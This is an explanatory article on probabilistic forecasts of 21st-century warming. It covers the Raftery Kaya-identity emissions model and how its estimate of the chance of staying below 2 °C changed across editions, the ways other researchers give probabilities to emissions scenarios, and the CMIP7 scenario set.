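A climate-model ensemble takes an emissions path as an input. Adrian Raftery, a statistician at the University of Washington, and several co-authors built a model that also forecasts emissions, so each simulated future contains both an emissions path and the warming it causes. The first edition, *Less than 2 °C warming by 2100 unlikely* (Raftery, Zimmer and colleagues, 2017), gave a 5% chance that warming in 2100 would be below 2 °C. *Country-based rate of emissions reductions should increase by 80%* (Liu and Raftery, 2021) added five years of data and again gave 5%. The latest edition, *Mitigation efforts to reduce carbon dioxide emissions and meet the Paris Agreement* (Jiang, Shi and Raftery, 2025), gives 17%. Nearly all of that increase comes from a change in how the model converts emissions into warming, rather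 than from a better outlook for emissions.

### From population to emissions

The forecasts start from the Kaya identity, named after the Japanese energy economist Yoichi Kaya:

CO₂ emissions = population × (GDP ÷ population) × (CO₂ emissions ÷ GDP)

The identity is true by definition, because population and GDP cancel. It is useful because each factor has a steadier history than their product. The last factor is carbon intensity, the carbon dioxide emitted per unit of economic output. *Forecasting emissions through Kaya identity using Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2022) sets out a fuller version that splits carbon intensity into energy used per unit of GDP and carbon dioxide per unit of energy. Raftery and his co-authors keep carbon intensity as a single factor and apply the identity to each country separately. The 2017 edition covers 152 countries with 98.7% of the world's people,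 and counts emissions from fossil fuels and cement but not from deforestation.

The Raftery projections use the United Nations' probabilistic population projections. The 2015 revision had a median of 11.2 billion people in 2100 and a 90% range of 9.7 to 12.9 billion.

For the other two factors they fit a Bayesian hierarchical model. Each country has its own parameters, and the model treats these as draws from a worldwide distribution, which it estimates at the same time. Estimates for a country with short or noisy records are therefore close to those for other countries, while estimates for a country with good records depend mostly on its own data.

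GDP per person follows two equations. U is the logarithm of GDP per person in the United States, which stands for the world's economic frontier, and G is the same quantity for another country:

Uₜ = Uₜ₋₁ + γ + error

Uₜ − Gₜ = φ(Uₜ₋₁ − Gₜ₋₁) + error

The frontier grows at an average rate γ, with random shocks that are never reversed. The model allows a different rate before 1973. Other countries close their gap with the frontier at a speed set by φ, which lies between 0 and 1. With φ = 0.98 the logarithmic gap halves in about 34 years, and with φ = 1 it never closes. These equations let a country such as China grow fast for a few decades without becoming implausibly rich by 2100. They also produce slow growth in much of the developing world, because the median estimate of φ was 1 in 110 of the 152 countries, which held 39% of the world's population.

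The logarithm of carbon intensity, I, follows a third equation:

Iₜ = bIₜ₋₁ + η(t − t̄) − δ + error

Here b sets how much of last year's value persists, η adds a trend over time measured from the midpoint t̄, and δ varies by country. When b is close to 1 and η is close to 0, intensity falls by roughly the same percentage each year, with random shocks. Small changes in b and η can greatly change the projected intensity for 2100 because their effects compound over decades.

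Raftery and colleagues fit this equation only to the years after a country's carbon intensity peaked. Thirteen countries, including Bangladesh, Malaysia and Morocco, had not clearly peaked by 2003, and the projections assume that their intensity began to fall at once in 2010. The model therefore has no phase of rising intensity like the one many countries went through as they industrialised. Raftery and colleagues deliberately chose this assumption, which favours low emissions.

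The model also links the errors in the two factors, with a correlation of −0.16, so when GDP per person is higher than expected, carbon intensity tends to be lower than expected. Part of this correlation may be arithmetic, because GDP is the denominator of carbon intensity and overestimating it makes intensity look too low by the same factor.

Each simulation draws a set of parameters that fits the data, draws random errors for every year and country, runs the equations to 2100, multiplies the three factors for each country and adds up the results. Many such simulations form the distribution of emissions. In the 2017 edition, GDP per person accounted for 50% of the uncertainty about emissions in 2100 (measured as variance on the logarithmic scale), carbon intensity for 48% and population for only 2%. Population contributes so little partly because it grows mostly in places that emit little.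 In the model, sub-Saharan Africa's population grows from 1 billion to 3.9 billion and its GDP grows about 21-fold, yet the region emits only about 6% of the world's carbon dioxide at the end of the century.

*Probabilistic Projections of Baseline 21st Century CO2 Emissions* (Srikrishnan, Guan and colleagues, 2019) presents a rival model in which population and income influence each other. Raftery's team simulates population separately because it found no significant correlation between its errors in population and its errors in the other two factors.

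### From emissions to warming

Warming is nearly proportional to the total carbon dioxide that people have emitted. As the concentration rises, each extra tonne in the air traps less additional heat, but a larger share of each emitted tonne stays in the air and the ocean takes up heat less readily, and these effects roughly cancel. Climate scientists call the ratio of warming to total emissions the transient climate response to cumulative CO₂ emissions, or TCRE. Because the yearly timing of emissions hardly matters, a forecaster can use the TCRE to estimate warming from total emissions without running a climate model.

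Jiang and colleagues take the TCRE from the IPCC's 2021 report, which drew on model ensembles and other evidence. They represent it as a normal distribution with a mean of 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes and a standard deviation of 0.18. The formula is then

warming in 2100 = warming in 2024 + TCRE × emissions from 2025 to 2100

plus an error term for everything else that moves the temperature.

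A simplified calculation, which treats the world as one country with constant growth rates, comes close to their results. Suppose population grows by 0.3% a year and GDP per person by 1.8%, while carbon intensity falls by 3.4%. Emissions then fall by about 1.3% a year. Starting from about 37 billion tonnes in 2024, they reach 14 billion in 2100, and the total for the 76 years is

37 × (1 − e^(−0.013 × 76)) ÷ 0.013 ≈ 1,790 billion tonnes

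At the mean TCRE of 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes, emissions of 1,790 billion tonnes add 0.8 °C to the 1.5 °C observed in 2024, bringing warming to 2.3 °C in 2100. Warming stays below 2 °C only if the TCRE is below 0.28 (0.5 ÷ 1.79). That threshold is 0.95 standard deviations below the mean, so the chance is 17%.

The full simulation's median is slightly higher, at 2.4 °C, because its emissions decline mostly late in the century and their total is larger. The simplified calculation does much worse for extreme warming. It gives a less than 2% chance of warming above 3 °C, compared with 9% in the full simulation, which includes futures with far higher emissions.

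The formula can also be used to find the emissions that would meet a temperature target. For an 80% chance of staying below 2 °C, the calculation uses the 80th percentile of the TCRE, which is 0.60. The remaining half a degree then allows about 830 billion tonnes (845 without rounding), and emissions would have to fall by 4.2% a year. This forecast is conditional because it fixes the emissions.

Two simplifications have large effects on the chance of staying below 2 °C. First, the projection starts from the temperature of a single, unusually warm year. Starting 0.1 °C lower would raise the chance in the simplified calculation from 17% to 26%. Second, the emissions forecast leaves out deforestation and other land-use change, although the TCRE applies to all carbon dioxide. According to the Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), land use accounts for about 5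 of the 43 billion tonnes that people will emit in 2026. If land-use emissions continued at that rate to 2100, they would add about 0.17 °C and reduce the chance to 11%.

### Three editions and two kinds of change

All the warming figures below are for 2100, relative to the late nineteenth century, with 90% ranges.

| Edition | Data up to | Source of the warming per tonne | Median warming and range | Below 2 °C | Above 3 °C |
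|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2010 | IPCC report of 2014 | 3.2 °C (2.0–4.9) | 5% | over 50% |
| 2021 | 2015 | 39 CMIP5 models | 2.8 °C (2.1–3.9) | 5% | not reported |
| 2025, rerun on old data | 2015 | IPCC report of 2021 | 2.6 °C (1.6–3.9) | 18% | 26% |
| 2025 | 2024 | IPCC report of 2021 | 2.4 °C (1.7–3.2) | 17% | 9% |

The second and third rows use data up to the same year, but the chance of staying below 2 °C is 5% in one and 18% in the other. The newer edition includes revised data, but the main difference is the warming per tonne. For each of 39 CMIP5 models, Liu and Raftery fitted a straight line relating projected temperature to cumulative fossil emissions, and they gave the models equal weight. The five slopes they list as examples run from 0.36 to 0.66 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes and average 0.55. The 2025 edition's distribution of warming per tonne has a lower mean and extends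 much further down, with nearly a third of it below 0.36.

With the 2021 edition's median emissions of 3,108 billion tonnes after 2015, the five slopes give 1.1 to 2.1 °C of further warming, while the 90% range of the TCRE gives 0.5 to 2.3 °C. Using the TCRE range lowers the bottom by 0.6 °C and raises the top by only 0.2 °C. The published range changed similarly, from 2.1–3.9 °C to 1.6–3.9 °C.

The two coefficients also measure different things. The CMIP5 runs respond to methane, aerosols and land-use change as well as fossil carbon dioxide, so Liu and Raftery's slopes give the total warming that accompanies each tonne of fossil carbon dioxide. The TCRE covers only the warming from carbon dioxide itself. Jiang and colleagues defend leaving out the other gases by noting that cumulative fossil emissions explain over 90% of the variance in projected temperature. That fit supports the 2021 slopes,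 which include the usual effect of the other gases, but it doesn't justify dropping that effect from the coefficient. Dropping it probably accounts for part of the rise from 5% to 18%.

The chance of staying below 2 °C is very sensitive to this coefficient. If the 2025 distribution kept its width but had a mean of 0.55, the average of the five slopes, the simplified calculation would give median warming of 2.5 °C and lower the chance of staying below 2 °C from 17% to 7%.

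The University of Washington's press release *The Paris Agreement is working but not well enough* (2025) obscured a change of method. It reported that the chance of staying below 2 °C had risen from 5% in 2015 to 17%, but the 5% comes from the 2021 edition and the 17% from the 2025 one. The 2025 paper reports that with one method throughout, the chance went from 18% to 17%. The accompanying fall from 26% to 9% in the chance of passing 3 °C does use the same method for both figures, so it must come from the emissions forecast.

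### Nine years of emissions as a test

The 2017 edition included three tests on past data. The authors fitted the model to data up to 1980, 1990 or 2000 and forecast emissions up to 2010. The largest error came from the rapid rise after 2000, driven mainly by China, but the rise fell inside the 90% interval each time. The three tests all end with the same decade, so they overlap heavily. The authors also knew the history up to 2010 when they chose the form of the model.

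The years after 2015 provide a better test because the authors published the model's form before most of those years had happened. Based on data up to 2015, the median forecast was for world emissions to rise 5.3% between 2015 and 2024. They rose 5.6%. Countries' pledges under the Paris Agreement (nationally determined contributions) implied a 7% fall.

An error of 0.3 percentage points is much smaller than the model's own uncertainty would suggest, since its 90% interval for the fall in carbon intensity alone ran from 8% to 27%. Some luck was involved, and it may have come from two errors that offset each other. Carbon intensity fell by 25%, more than the median forecast of 20%, while GDP grew by 41%, more than the growth of about 32% implied by the median forecasts for emissions and intensity (1.053 ÷ 0.80 = 1.32).

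By these figures, the errors in the forecasts of intensity and GDP cancelled. The forecast of intensity combined with the actual growth in GDP would have given a 13% rise in emissions, while the actual fall in intensity combined with the forecast growth in GDP would have given a fall of about 1%.

But the GDP growth figure is doubtful. The annual growth rates in the International Monetary Fund's *Statistical Appendix* (2024) compound to about 31% over the same nine years, including a projection for 2024. Smeeton, in *Paris Agreement at ten*, reports an analysis by the Energy and Climate Intelligence Unit, a British research group, that puts growth since 2015 at just under 28%. If GDP grew less, carbon intensity also fell less, because emissions are measured separately.

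| World, 2015–2024 | Median forecast | Outcome, Jiang and colleagues | Outcome with IMF growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions | +5.3% | +5.6% | +5.6% |
| GDP | about +32% | +41% | +31% |
| Carbon intensity | −20% | −25% | about −19% |

With the IMF's growth rates, there were hardly any errors to cancel: the forecasts of both parts were almost exactly right.

The same discrepancy appears for the United States alone, so it does not arise only from different ways of adding up countries to get world growth. Jiang and colleagues report that US emissions fell by 10% and US carbon intensity by 32%, which implies GDP growth of about 32%, whereas the IMF rates compound to 24%. One possible cause is the join between two data sources. They used a long historical series up to 2022 and extended it to 2024 with IMF figures for GDP per person. If those figures were in current prices, two years of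 inflation would count as growth. This is a conjecture, but it would fit the size of the excess, about 7% for the United States and 8% for the world.

The GDP figures matter because the new forecast for 2100 relies on the faster fall in carbon intensity. With data to 2015, the median projection was a 10% fall in annual emissions over the rest of the century, with a 90% range of 15 to 71 billion tonnes in 2100. With data to 2024, the median fall is 64% and the range is 7 to 25 billion tonnes. The new median, about 13 billion tonnes, is below the old range.

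That is a strange result for a forecast that had just predicted emissions almost perfectly. If the old range was sound, there was less than a 5% chance that emissions in 2100 would be as low as the new median. The authors attribute the revision to carbon intensity, which fell by 3.1% a year instead of the forecast 2.4%. If the IMF's growth rates are right, intensity fell by 2.4% a year, as forecast. Higher GDP growth in the data would also raise the forecast of future GDP, but this need not offset the slower decline in intensity, as it does for past emissions. In the model, countries' rapid growth slows as they approach the frontier, while the decline in intensity continues to 2100.

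The fall from 26% to 9% in the chance of passing 3 °C is therefore uncertain until someone refits the model with a consistent GDP series. The paper also overstates how much uncertainty has shrunk. It reports that the range for emissions in 2100 narrowed by 75%, but a fall in width from 56 to 18 billion tonnes is 68%. Most of that narrowing comes from the lower level of emissions. The top of the range fell from 4.7 to 3.6 times the bottom, a much smaller change on the logarithmic scale the model uses. The paper's discussion also applies the 75% figure to temperature, although its results show that the temperature range narrowed by 36%.

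Errors also cancelled between countries. US emissions fell by 10%, compared with a median forecast of a 2% rise, and German emissions fell by 28%, compared with a forecast of a 2% fall. The world total could match its forecast only because emissions elsewhere were higher than expected. Counting how many of the 157 countries in the latest edition had emissions inside their own 90% intervals would test the model's coverage far better than checking one world total.

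None of this tests the warming forecast. Over those nine years people emitted about 330 billion tonnes of fossil carbon dioxide. At the mean TCRE that adds 0.15 °C, and the 90% range for the TCRE gives 0.05 to 0.25 °C. Internal variability can change a single year's temperature by as much as that. Liu and Raftery did test their temperature model, using data up to 2005 to forecast 2006–2015, and the observations fell well within the intervals. But models with coefficients of 0.45 and 0.55 would forecast nearly the same temperatures over ten years, although they give very different chances of staying below 2 °C in 2100.

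Emissions data since 2024 do not yet show whether the old forecast or the new one is more accurate. Enerdata's *Global Carbon Budget projects 0.4% decline in global fossil CO2 emissions* (2026) gives 38.4 billion tonnes for 2025 and projects 38.2 billion for 2026, with a range from a 1.5% fall to a 0.6% rise. Jiang and colleagues' simulations gave a 90% chance that emissions would peak by 2045, with 2024 the most likely single year at 22%. The 2025 figure makes a 2024 peak unlikely, but this is consistent with the simulations because they gave a 78% chance that emissions would not peak that year.

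### Whether the forecast is unconditional

The Raftery projections are unconditional in the sense that they average over thousands of emissions paths, but the probabilities of those paths come from how economies and carbon intensity have behaved since 1960. The climate scientist Michael Mann objected to this when the first edition appeared, telling Gizmodo that nobody can forecast political will from past trends because too many other things influence it. He also pointed out that renewable energy had grown faster than many market forecasters expected.

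Raftery and colleagues had partly answered this in their paper. They wrote that their model was not a "business as usual" scenario, because the data already included the effects of decades of climate legislation. They left out a sudden switch to cheap alternative energy as speculative, because carbon intensity in most countries had fallen steadily after its peak, and cheaper fossil fuels could equally raise it.

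The model includes policy changes similar in kind and size to past ones. It has no term for a lasting break, such as a global carbon price or the collapse of existing climate laws. That kind of break would change the trend, and the model's uncertainty about trends comes from past differences between countries and years.

The title of the 2017 paper says without qualification that warming below 2 °C is unlikely, but the authors are more careful in the text. They write that their forecasts are "best thought of as projections", which hold only if future trends stay broadly within the range seen over the previous 50 years, and note that they are forecasting up to 90 years ahead with a model tested over 30. The 2021 edition attaches "on current trends" to its 5%, and Jiang and colleagues call their temperature projections "conditional on current emission trajectories". The authors therefore present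 these forecasts as conditional, although the condition is much looser than a single emissions path.

The latest edition shows how much the condition matters by repeating the calculation under the assumption that countries keep their Paris pledges, which mostly run to 2030. Countries made their first pledges around 2015 and have since strengthened many of them in a second round.

| Assumption | First-round pledges: median warming, chance below 2 °C | Second-round pledges: median warming, chance below 2 °C |
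|---|---|---|
| Current trends, no extra effort | 2.4 °C, 17% | 2.4 °C, 17% |
| Pledges met, then a return to current trends | 2.3 °C, 20% | 2.2 °C, 26% |
| Pledges met, then cuts continue at the same rate | 2.1 °C, 34% | 2.0 °C, 53% |
| As above, but the United States stays on its current trend | 2.2 °C, 27% | 2.1 °C, 41% |

The most favourable of these futures is very improbable under the model, which gives China an 8% chance of meeting its second-round pledge, Germany 22%, and the United States, India and Japan close to zero. Someone who accepts those chances has little reason to move far from 17%, but someone who agrees with Mann that past behaviour is a poor guide to politics might put a 25% chance on a lasting policy change with the same effect as the most favourable future. The overall chance of staying below 2 °C would then be about 0.25 × 53% + 0.75 × 17%, or 26%. This calculation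 is rough because the 17% already includes some futures in which emissions fall quickly. A lasting reversal of climate policy would also need its own probability, which would lower the result.

Raftery, in *Did the Paris Climate Agreement Work?* (2025), says the data are consistent with the agreement having caused the recent decline in carbon intensity, but doesn't claim to know whether it did. This uncertainty also limits the forecast, because the model gives the same forecast regardless of what caused the decline. If a one-off round of policies caused it, extending the decline to 2100 assumes that governments will keep adding new ones. If cheaper technology caused it, the decline might continue with much less political effort.

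Its use of logarithms also means that a simulated country's emissions can become very small but never reach zero or go negative, as they would if the country removed more carbon dioxide from the air than it emitted. Liu and Raftery acknowledge this, and argue that there is too little evidence for large-scale removal to rely on it. But the 2025 edition cites the bottom of its range for 2100, 7 billion tonnes, as a sign that net zero is unlikely this century. The simulations can't be used to estimate how likely net zero is, because none of them could have reached it. That estimate requires a judgement about future policy and technology, which some forecasters try to get directly by asking experts to put probabilities on emissions.

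## Giving probabilities to emissions scenarios

In 2000 the IPCC published 40 emissions scenarios for the twenty-first century, developed by six modelling teams, and described them in its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* as "equally valid with no assigned probabilities of occurrence". The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (*Nature*, May 2001), arguing that the world must work out how likely warming is before it can combat it. Two months later Grübler and Nakicenovic (2001), in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, replied that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and not guess which is most likely. Nebojsa Nakicenovic was the lead author of the scenarios report.

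### The dispute of 2001

Planners such as the dyke engineer need an overall probability. One argument for publishing one, as the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) summarised it, is that if experts don't assign probabilities, decision-makers will do so themselves, without the established techniques for controlling biases in judgement.

The designers of RCP8.5 chose it to represent the top 10% of forcing among the scenarios published by 2007. That 10% is a share of published scenarios, not a probability. According to Venmans and Carr, it was common by the early 2010s to treat RCP8.5 as "business as usual", which gave the highest path the largest weight without stating a probability.

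Giving probabilities to scenarios requires judging how likely they are, not just counting them. Zhang (2026), in *Quantifying Decarbonization Speed Across Climate Scenarios*, measured how fast 126 published scenarios reduce carbon dioxide per unit of energy. About 70% of them halve it faster than the European Union, which took almost sixty years from 1965. Modellers write many scenarios with ambitious policies because governments want to know what such policies would involve, so the 70% is not the probability that the world will beat the European record.

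Grübler and Nakicenovic objected to giving emissions scenarios probabilities because people choose emissions. Nobody can run the century many times and count the outcomes, and people may change their behaviour when they hear a forecast. A published 60% chance of passing 2 °C could prompt policies that make that figure wrong. Dessai and Hulme (2004), in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, call this kind of reaction "largely intractable" for prediction, though they leave open whether probabilities are useful for planning.

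The fact that emissions depend on human choices doesn't alone rule out giving them probabilities. People also choose how many children to have, and the United Nations publishes probabilistic population forecasts. But births result from many millions of separate decisions, so forecasters can rely on averages, whereas climate policy depends on a few large governments that watch one another, and a single election can affect a large share of the world's emissions. The objection that emissions are chosen matters little to an engineer designing a dyke, whose own decisions barely affect them. For the government of a large emitter, however, an unconditional forecast is partly a forecast of its own decisions.

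Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004), in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, argue against consensus probabilities on different grounds. They describe climate policy as a problem of "deep uncertainty", in which decision-makers do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities of its inputs, or the values by which to rank the results. They expect each side to believe the experts whose probabilities suit its politics, and they worry that people will mistake any published distribution for fact.

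An alternative to assigning probabilities at the outset is to start with a policy and search thousands of simulated futures for those in which it does badly. Analysts then ask how probable those futures would have to be to justify choosing a different policy. Suppose a higher dyke costs an extra €10 million and prevents €100 million of damage if warming passes 3 °C. It is worth building, on average, if the chance of passing 3 °C is above 10%. The builder only needs to know whether the chance is above 10%, and can ignore disagreement over whether it is 20% or 40%.

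Lempert and colleagues concede that their approach is no less subjective, since analysts still choose the models, the input ranges and the policies to compare. They also accept that ordinary probabilities work better where the science sets clear limits or there are few ways to hedge. Analysts using their method still need a probability estimate to compare with the threshold, though it can be less precise.

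The dispute returned in 2020, when the climate scientists Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters called in *Nature* for assigning probabilities to emissions scenarios. *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis* (2020) responded with much the same argument as Lempert and colleagues, favouring early steps that leave room to change course as emissions turn out higher or lower. Slides by Van Vuuren and Riahi propose a compromise that assigns probabilities to factors such as population and technology but uses separate scenarios for whether governments adopt stringent climate policy. This produces forecasts conditional on policy, without estimating the probability of the policy itself, which is the hardest to assign.

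### Between current policies and pledges

Venmans and Carr tried to estimate how likely different emissions scenarios are. They reviewed studies that project emissions if governments add no new policies or if they keep all their pledges. Most current-policy studies project 2050 emissions between 28% below and 21% above the 2019 level. Venmans and Carr place these between the scenarios SSP4-3.4 and SSP2-4.5. In the pledge studies, emissions fall by 38% to 54%, slightly less than in SSP1-2.6.

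They gave 70% of the probability to those three scenarios, 15% to SSP1-1.9, where emissions cuts go beyond the pledges, and 15% to the three scenarios with higher emissions than SSP2-4.5.

Venmans and Carr gave SSP1-1.9 a low probability because it requires energy investment to quadruple within a decade and many coal plants to close early. They list figures showing that existing and planned infrastructure will emit about 790 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, close to the 890 billion tonne budget for staying below 2 °C. The high scenarios look unlikely because solar power and batteries became 85% cheaper between 2010 and 2019 and will stay cheap even if governments abandon their climate policies. Venmans and Carr still kept the probability of these scenarios at 15% or more, partly because cutting emissions may cost more than governments will accept. They add that experts in the early 1940s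 would have forecast today's economy and politics badly.

To turn the weights into a chance of passing 3 °C, they treat warming under each scenario as normally distributed. A 90% range spans 3.29 standard deviations. For SSP2-4.5 the range is 2.1 to 3.5 °C, so the standard deviation is 1.4 ÷ 3.29, or 0.43 °C. The threshold of 3 °C is 0.3 °C above the best estimate, and 24% of the distribution lies beyond it. Multiplying by the scenario's weight of 20% gives 4.8 percentage points. The same steps for all seven scenarios give:

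| Scenario | Weight | Warming in 2081–2100 and 90% range | Chance above 3 °C | Contribution (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1-1.9 | 15% | 1.4 °C (1.0–1.8) | 0% | 0.0 |
| SSP1-2.6 | 25% | 1.8 °C (1.3–2.4) | 0% | 0.0 |
| SSP4-3.4 | 25% | 2.25 °C (1.7–3.0) | 3% | 0.7 |
| SSP2-4.5 | 20% | 2.7 °C (2.1–3.5) | 24% | 4.8 |
| SSP4-6.0 | 10% | 3.2 °C (2.4–4.0) | 66% | 6.6 |
| SSP3-7.0 | 4% | 3.6 °C (2.8–4.6) | 86% | 3.5 |
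| SSP5-8.5 | 1% | 4.4 °C (3.3–5.7) | 97% | 1.0 |
| All | 100% | | | 16.6 |

The total matches the published figure. Two thirds of it comes from the three highest scenarios, which Venmans and Carr gave a combined weight of 15%, a round number they chose by judgement. Raising that weight from 10% to 20% increases the chance of passing 3 °C from 13% to 21%.

The weights matter much less at earlier dates:

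| Period | Chance above 2 °C | Warming with a 10% chance of being exceeded | With a 5% chance | With a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2040 | under 1% | 1.7 °C | 1.8 °C | 1.9 °C |
| 2041–2060 | 33% | 2.2 °C | 2.3 °C | 2.6 °C |
| 2081–2100 | 61% | 3.2 °C | 3.6 °C | 4.3 °C |

Venmans and Carr repeated the calculation with three other sets of weights, including one that spreads 90% of the probability evenly over the five lowest scenarios. The figures for 2021–2040 did not change, and the chance of passing 2 °C in 2041–2060 stayed close to one third. For 2081–2100, the warming with a 5% chance of being exceeded varied from 3.4 to 3.9 °C. Venmans and Carr offer their weights as a starting guess for others to revise, and they have published a spreadsheet where users can enter their own.

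### Asking experts: the RFF projections

Resources for the Future (RFF), a research institute in Washington, led a team that replaced a handful of weighted scenarios with 10,000 equally probable ones that run to 2300. RFF's *Will Nations Meet the Paris Agreement's Emissions and Temperature Goals?* describes how the team built them. Population comes from the statistical method behind the United Nations forecasts. GDP per person comes from a statistical model that the team adjusted towards experts' forecasts, giving those forecasts more weight in later years. A second group of experts gave ranges for emissions of carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide at different levels of economic growth.

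Venmans and Carr report that this survey consisted of ten two-hour interviews in July and August 2021. The team gave more weight to experts who did better on questions with known answers. It asked the experts to account for the climate policies they expected, so the projections are not conditional on a policy scenario. They do, however, rely on ten people's judgement of how likely future policies are.

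In *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble*, Sarofim, Smith and colleagues (2024) ran each of the 10,000 emissions paths through 1,001 versions of FaIR, a simple climate model. All the versions were consistent with observed warming and with the IPCC's assessment of climate sensitivity. The median forcing in 2100 is 5.1 watts per square metre, with a 90% range of 3.3 to 7.1. Median warming is 2.8 °C (1.7 to 4.2), and the chance of exceeding 2 °C is 88%.

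Forcing passes 8.5 watts per square metre by 2100 in 0.53% of the runs, but only three of the 10,000 emissions paths (0.03%) have higher carbon dioxide emissions in 2100 than SSP5-8.5. The first share is about 18 times larger because the climate model adds its own uncertainty. If land and oceans absorb less carbon dioxide than expected, or methane builds up faster, a somewhat lower emissions path can still reach that level of forcing.

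Ten million runs make the 0.53% estimate look more certain than it is, since they all draw on the same small group of experts. Expert interviews are most informative about the middle of a distribution, and nobody has a track record of judging one-in-200 events that unfold over eighty years.

A simple approximation shows how sensitive the figure is to the experts' upper limits. A normal distribution with a median of 5.1 and a 95th percentile of 7.1 puts about 0.26% of the probability above 8.5, somewhat less than the full simulation. Raising the 95th percentile by 0.5 W/m², to 7.6, increases this to 1.3%, about five times as much. An error of that size in the upper limits would be hard to detect. Separately, if there is a 2% chance that the experts have misjudged the century so badly that the true probability is one in four, the 0.53% roughly doubles, to 1.0%.

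Such errors could change the practical conclusion, because Sarofim and colleagues treat a high scenario as relevant to policy once its probability reaches 1%. They advise scepticism about the tails and note that FaIR leaves out carbon from thawing permafrost, which would add to the forcing.

Estimates of this tail have also changed a lot. Sarofim and colleagues cite a calculation from about 15 years earlier whose 95th percentile was equivalent to 11.6 watts per square metre in 2100, with median warming as high as 5.1 °C. The estimated chance of passing 8.5 watts per square metre has since dropped from more than 10% to about 0.5%, mostly because forecasters now expect lower emissions. Cheaper renewable energy justifies much of the change, but an estimate that has fallen this far in 15 years may well change again.

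### Inferring policy from carbon prices

Researchers at the EDHEC Climate Institute, part of a French business school, tried to assign probabilities to emissions scenarios without asking anyone about future emissions. In *Why we need climate scenario probabilities and how to get them*, Rebonato uses the carbon price as a measure of how hard governments will try to cut emissions. A model of the economy and climate converts each price into a speed of decarbonisation and then into warming.

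One of the two versions assumes as little as possible about the price x. It cannot be negative or consume the whole economy, and its average should equal the price of an emissions permit in the European market. The distribution that satisfies these conditions while adding the least further information, called the maximum-entropy distribution, has the form

p(x) = K e^(−λx)

where λ depends on the average and K makes the probabilities sum to one. Low prices are the most probable. If the upper limit is far away, the chance of a price more than twice the average is about 14%, whatever the average is.

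The other version uses economists' estimates of the damage done by a tonne of carbon dioxide, which is also the carbon price they recommend. EDHEC Climate Institute's *How to Assign Probabilities to Climate Scenarios* describes a collection of 5,905 such estimates from 207 studies. Because governments have long charged much less than economists recommend, the researchers shifted the whole distribution of estimates downwards.

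Both versions give similar results, with a 35–40% chance of passing 3 °C and no more than a few percent for staying below 1.5 °C. Rebonato's article gives two values for the median, about 2.7 °C and about 2.5 °C. He finds the agreement between the versions reassuring, and Rebonato, Melin and Zhang (2026) report in *Climate scenarios probabilities maximum entropy and indirect elicitation* that the results hold under many modelling assumptions. But the versions agree partly because both use today's permit price, which sets the average in one and the size of the downward shift in the other.

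A carbon price is also an incomplete measure of effort. Cheap solar power reduces emissions even where there is no carbon price, and Europe's permit price is a poor guide to policy in India. The "least information" approach is less neutral than it sounds, because its result depends on the quantity it is applied to. Spreading probability as evenly as possible over carbon prices gives a different distribution of warming from spreading it evenly over speeds of decarbonisation.

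### Why the estimates differ

| Estimate | Source of the emissions probabilities | Median warming | Below 2 °C | Above 3 °C | Upper tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venmans and Carr (2081–2100) | Judgement, anchored on current policies and pledges | about 2.2 °C | 39% | 17% | 1% chance above 4.3 °C |
| Sarofim and colleagues (2100) | Statistical models and RFF's expert surveys | 2.8 °C | 12% | about 40% | 5% chance above 4.2 °C |
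| EDHEC (2100) | Carbon prices stay well below economists' advice | 2.5–2.7 °C | not reported | 35–40% | not reported |

The 2.2 °C and "about 40%" figures are interpolations from published percentiles. The latest Raftery projections, which extrapolate historical trends in carbon intensity, give only a 9% chance of exceeding 3 °C.

Most of the gap between Venmans and Carr's estimate and the RFF-based one comes from emissions. Sarofim and colleagues report how many RFF paths exceed each scenario's total emissions to 2100, which allows a rough estimate of the weights the RFF experts would have given Venmans and Carr's seven scenarios. If the probability between neighbouring scenarios is split equally between them, the weights from lowest to highest emissions are about 5, 5, 25, 31, 20, 13 and 1%. Using these weights in the earlier calculation raises the chance of passing 3 °C from 17% to 33%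 and lowers the chance of staying below 2 °C to 17%. The rest of the gap comes from differences between the climate models and between the periods they cover.

The largest disagreement is about very low emissions. Venmans and Carr gave SSP1-1.9 and SSP1-2.6 a combined probability of 40%, but only about 8% of the RFF paths emit less in total than SSP1-2.6. They knew they were more optimistic than the RFF experts and pointed out that Indonesia, China and India had made new pledges since those experts were interviewed. The new pledges justify some increase in probability, but a fivefold increase requires much more confidence in them than Venmans and Carr's own evidence supports. In a survey they cite, climate negotiators and scientists rated the credibility of most other countries' pledges below the midpoint of a five-point scale.

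At the dyke builder's threshold of 10%, all three estimates in the table favour the higher dyke. If the extra height cost €25 million, the threshold would be 25%, and the choice would depend on whose emissions probabilities the builder used.

### The scenarios for CMIP7

The scenario designers for the next round of climate-model runs, CMIP7, published their set in April 2026, again without probabilities. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, explains how they chose the seven paths. Earlier sets included "baseline" scenarios with no climate policy. The new set starts from existing policies and assumes that governments weaken, freeze or strengthen them. Emissions stay close to observed trends up to 2025, so the paths separate only from 2026.

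Using FaIR, Hausfather calculated the warming under each path:

| Scenario | Storyline | CO₂ emissions, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Warming in 2100 and 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Governments roll back policies | 3,820 | 3.3 °C (2.6–4.4) |
| Medium | Policies stay as in 2025 | 2,814 | 2.9 °C (2.2–3.9) |
| High-to-low | High until mid-century, net zero by 2100 | 2,566 | 2.8 °C (2.1–4.0) |
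| Medium-low | Medium until 2040, net zero by 2100 | 1,757 | 2.3 °C (1.7–3.3) |
| Low | Warming likely stays below 2 °C | 673 | 1.8 °C (1.3–2.7) |
| Low-to-negative | Large overshoot of 1.5 °C, then net removal | 384 | 1.7 °C (1.2–2.5) |
| Very low | As little overshoot of 1.5 °C as plausible | 310 | 1.6 °C (1.1–2.5) |

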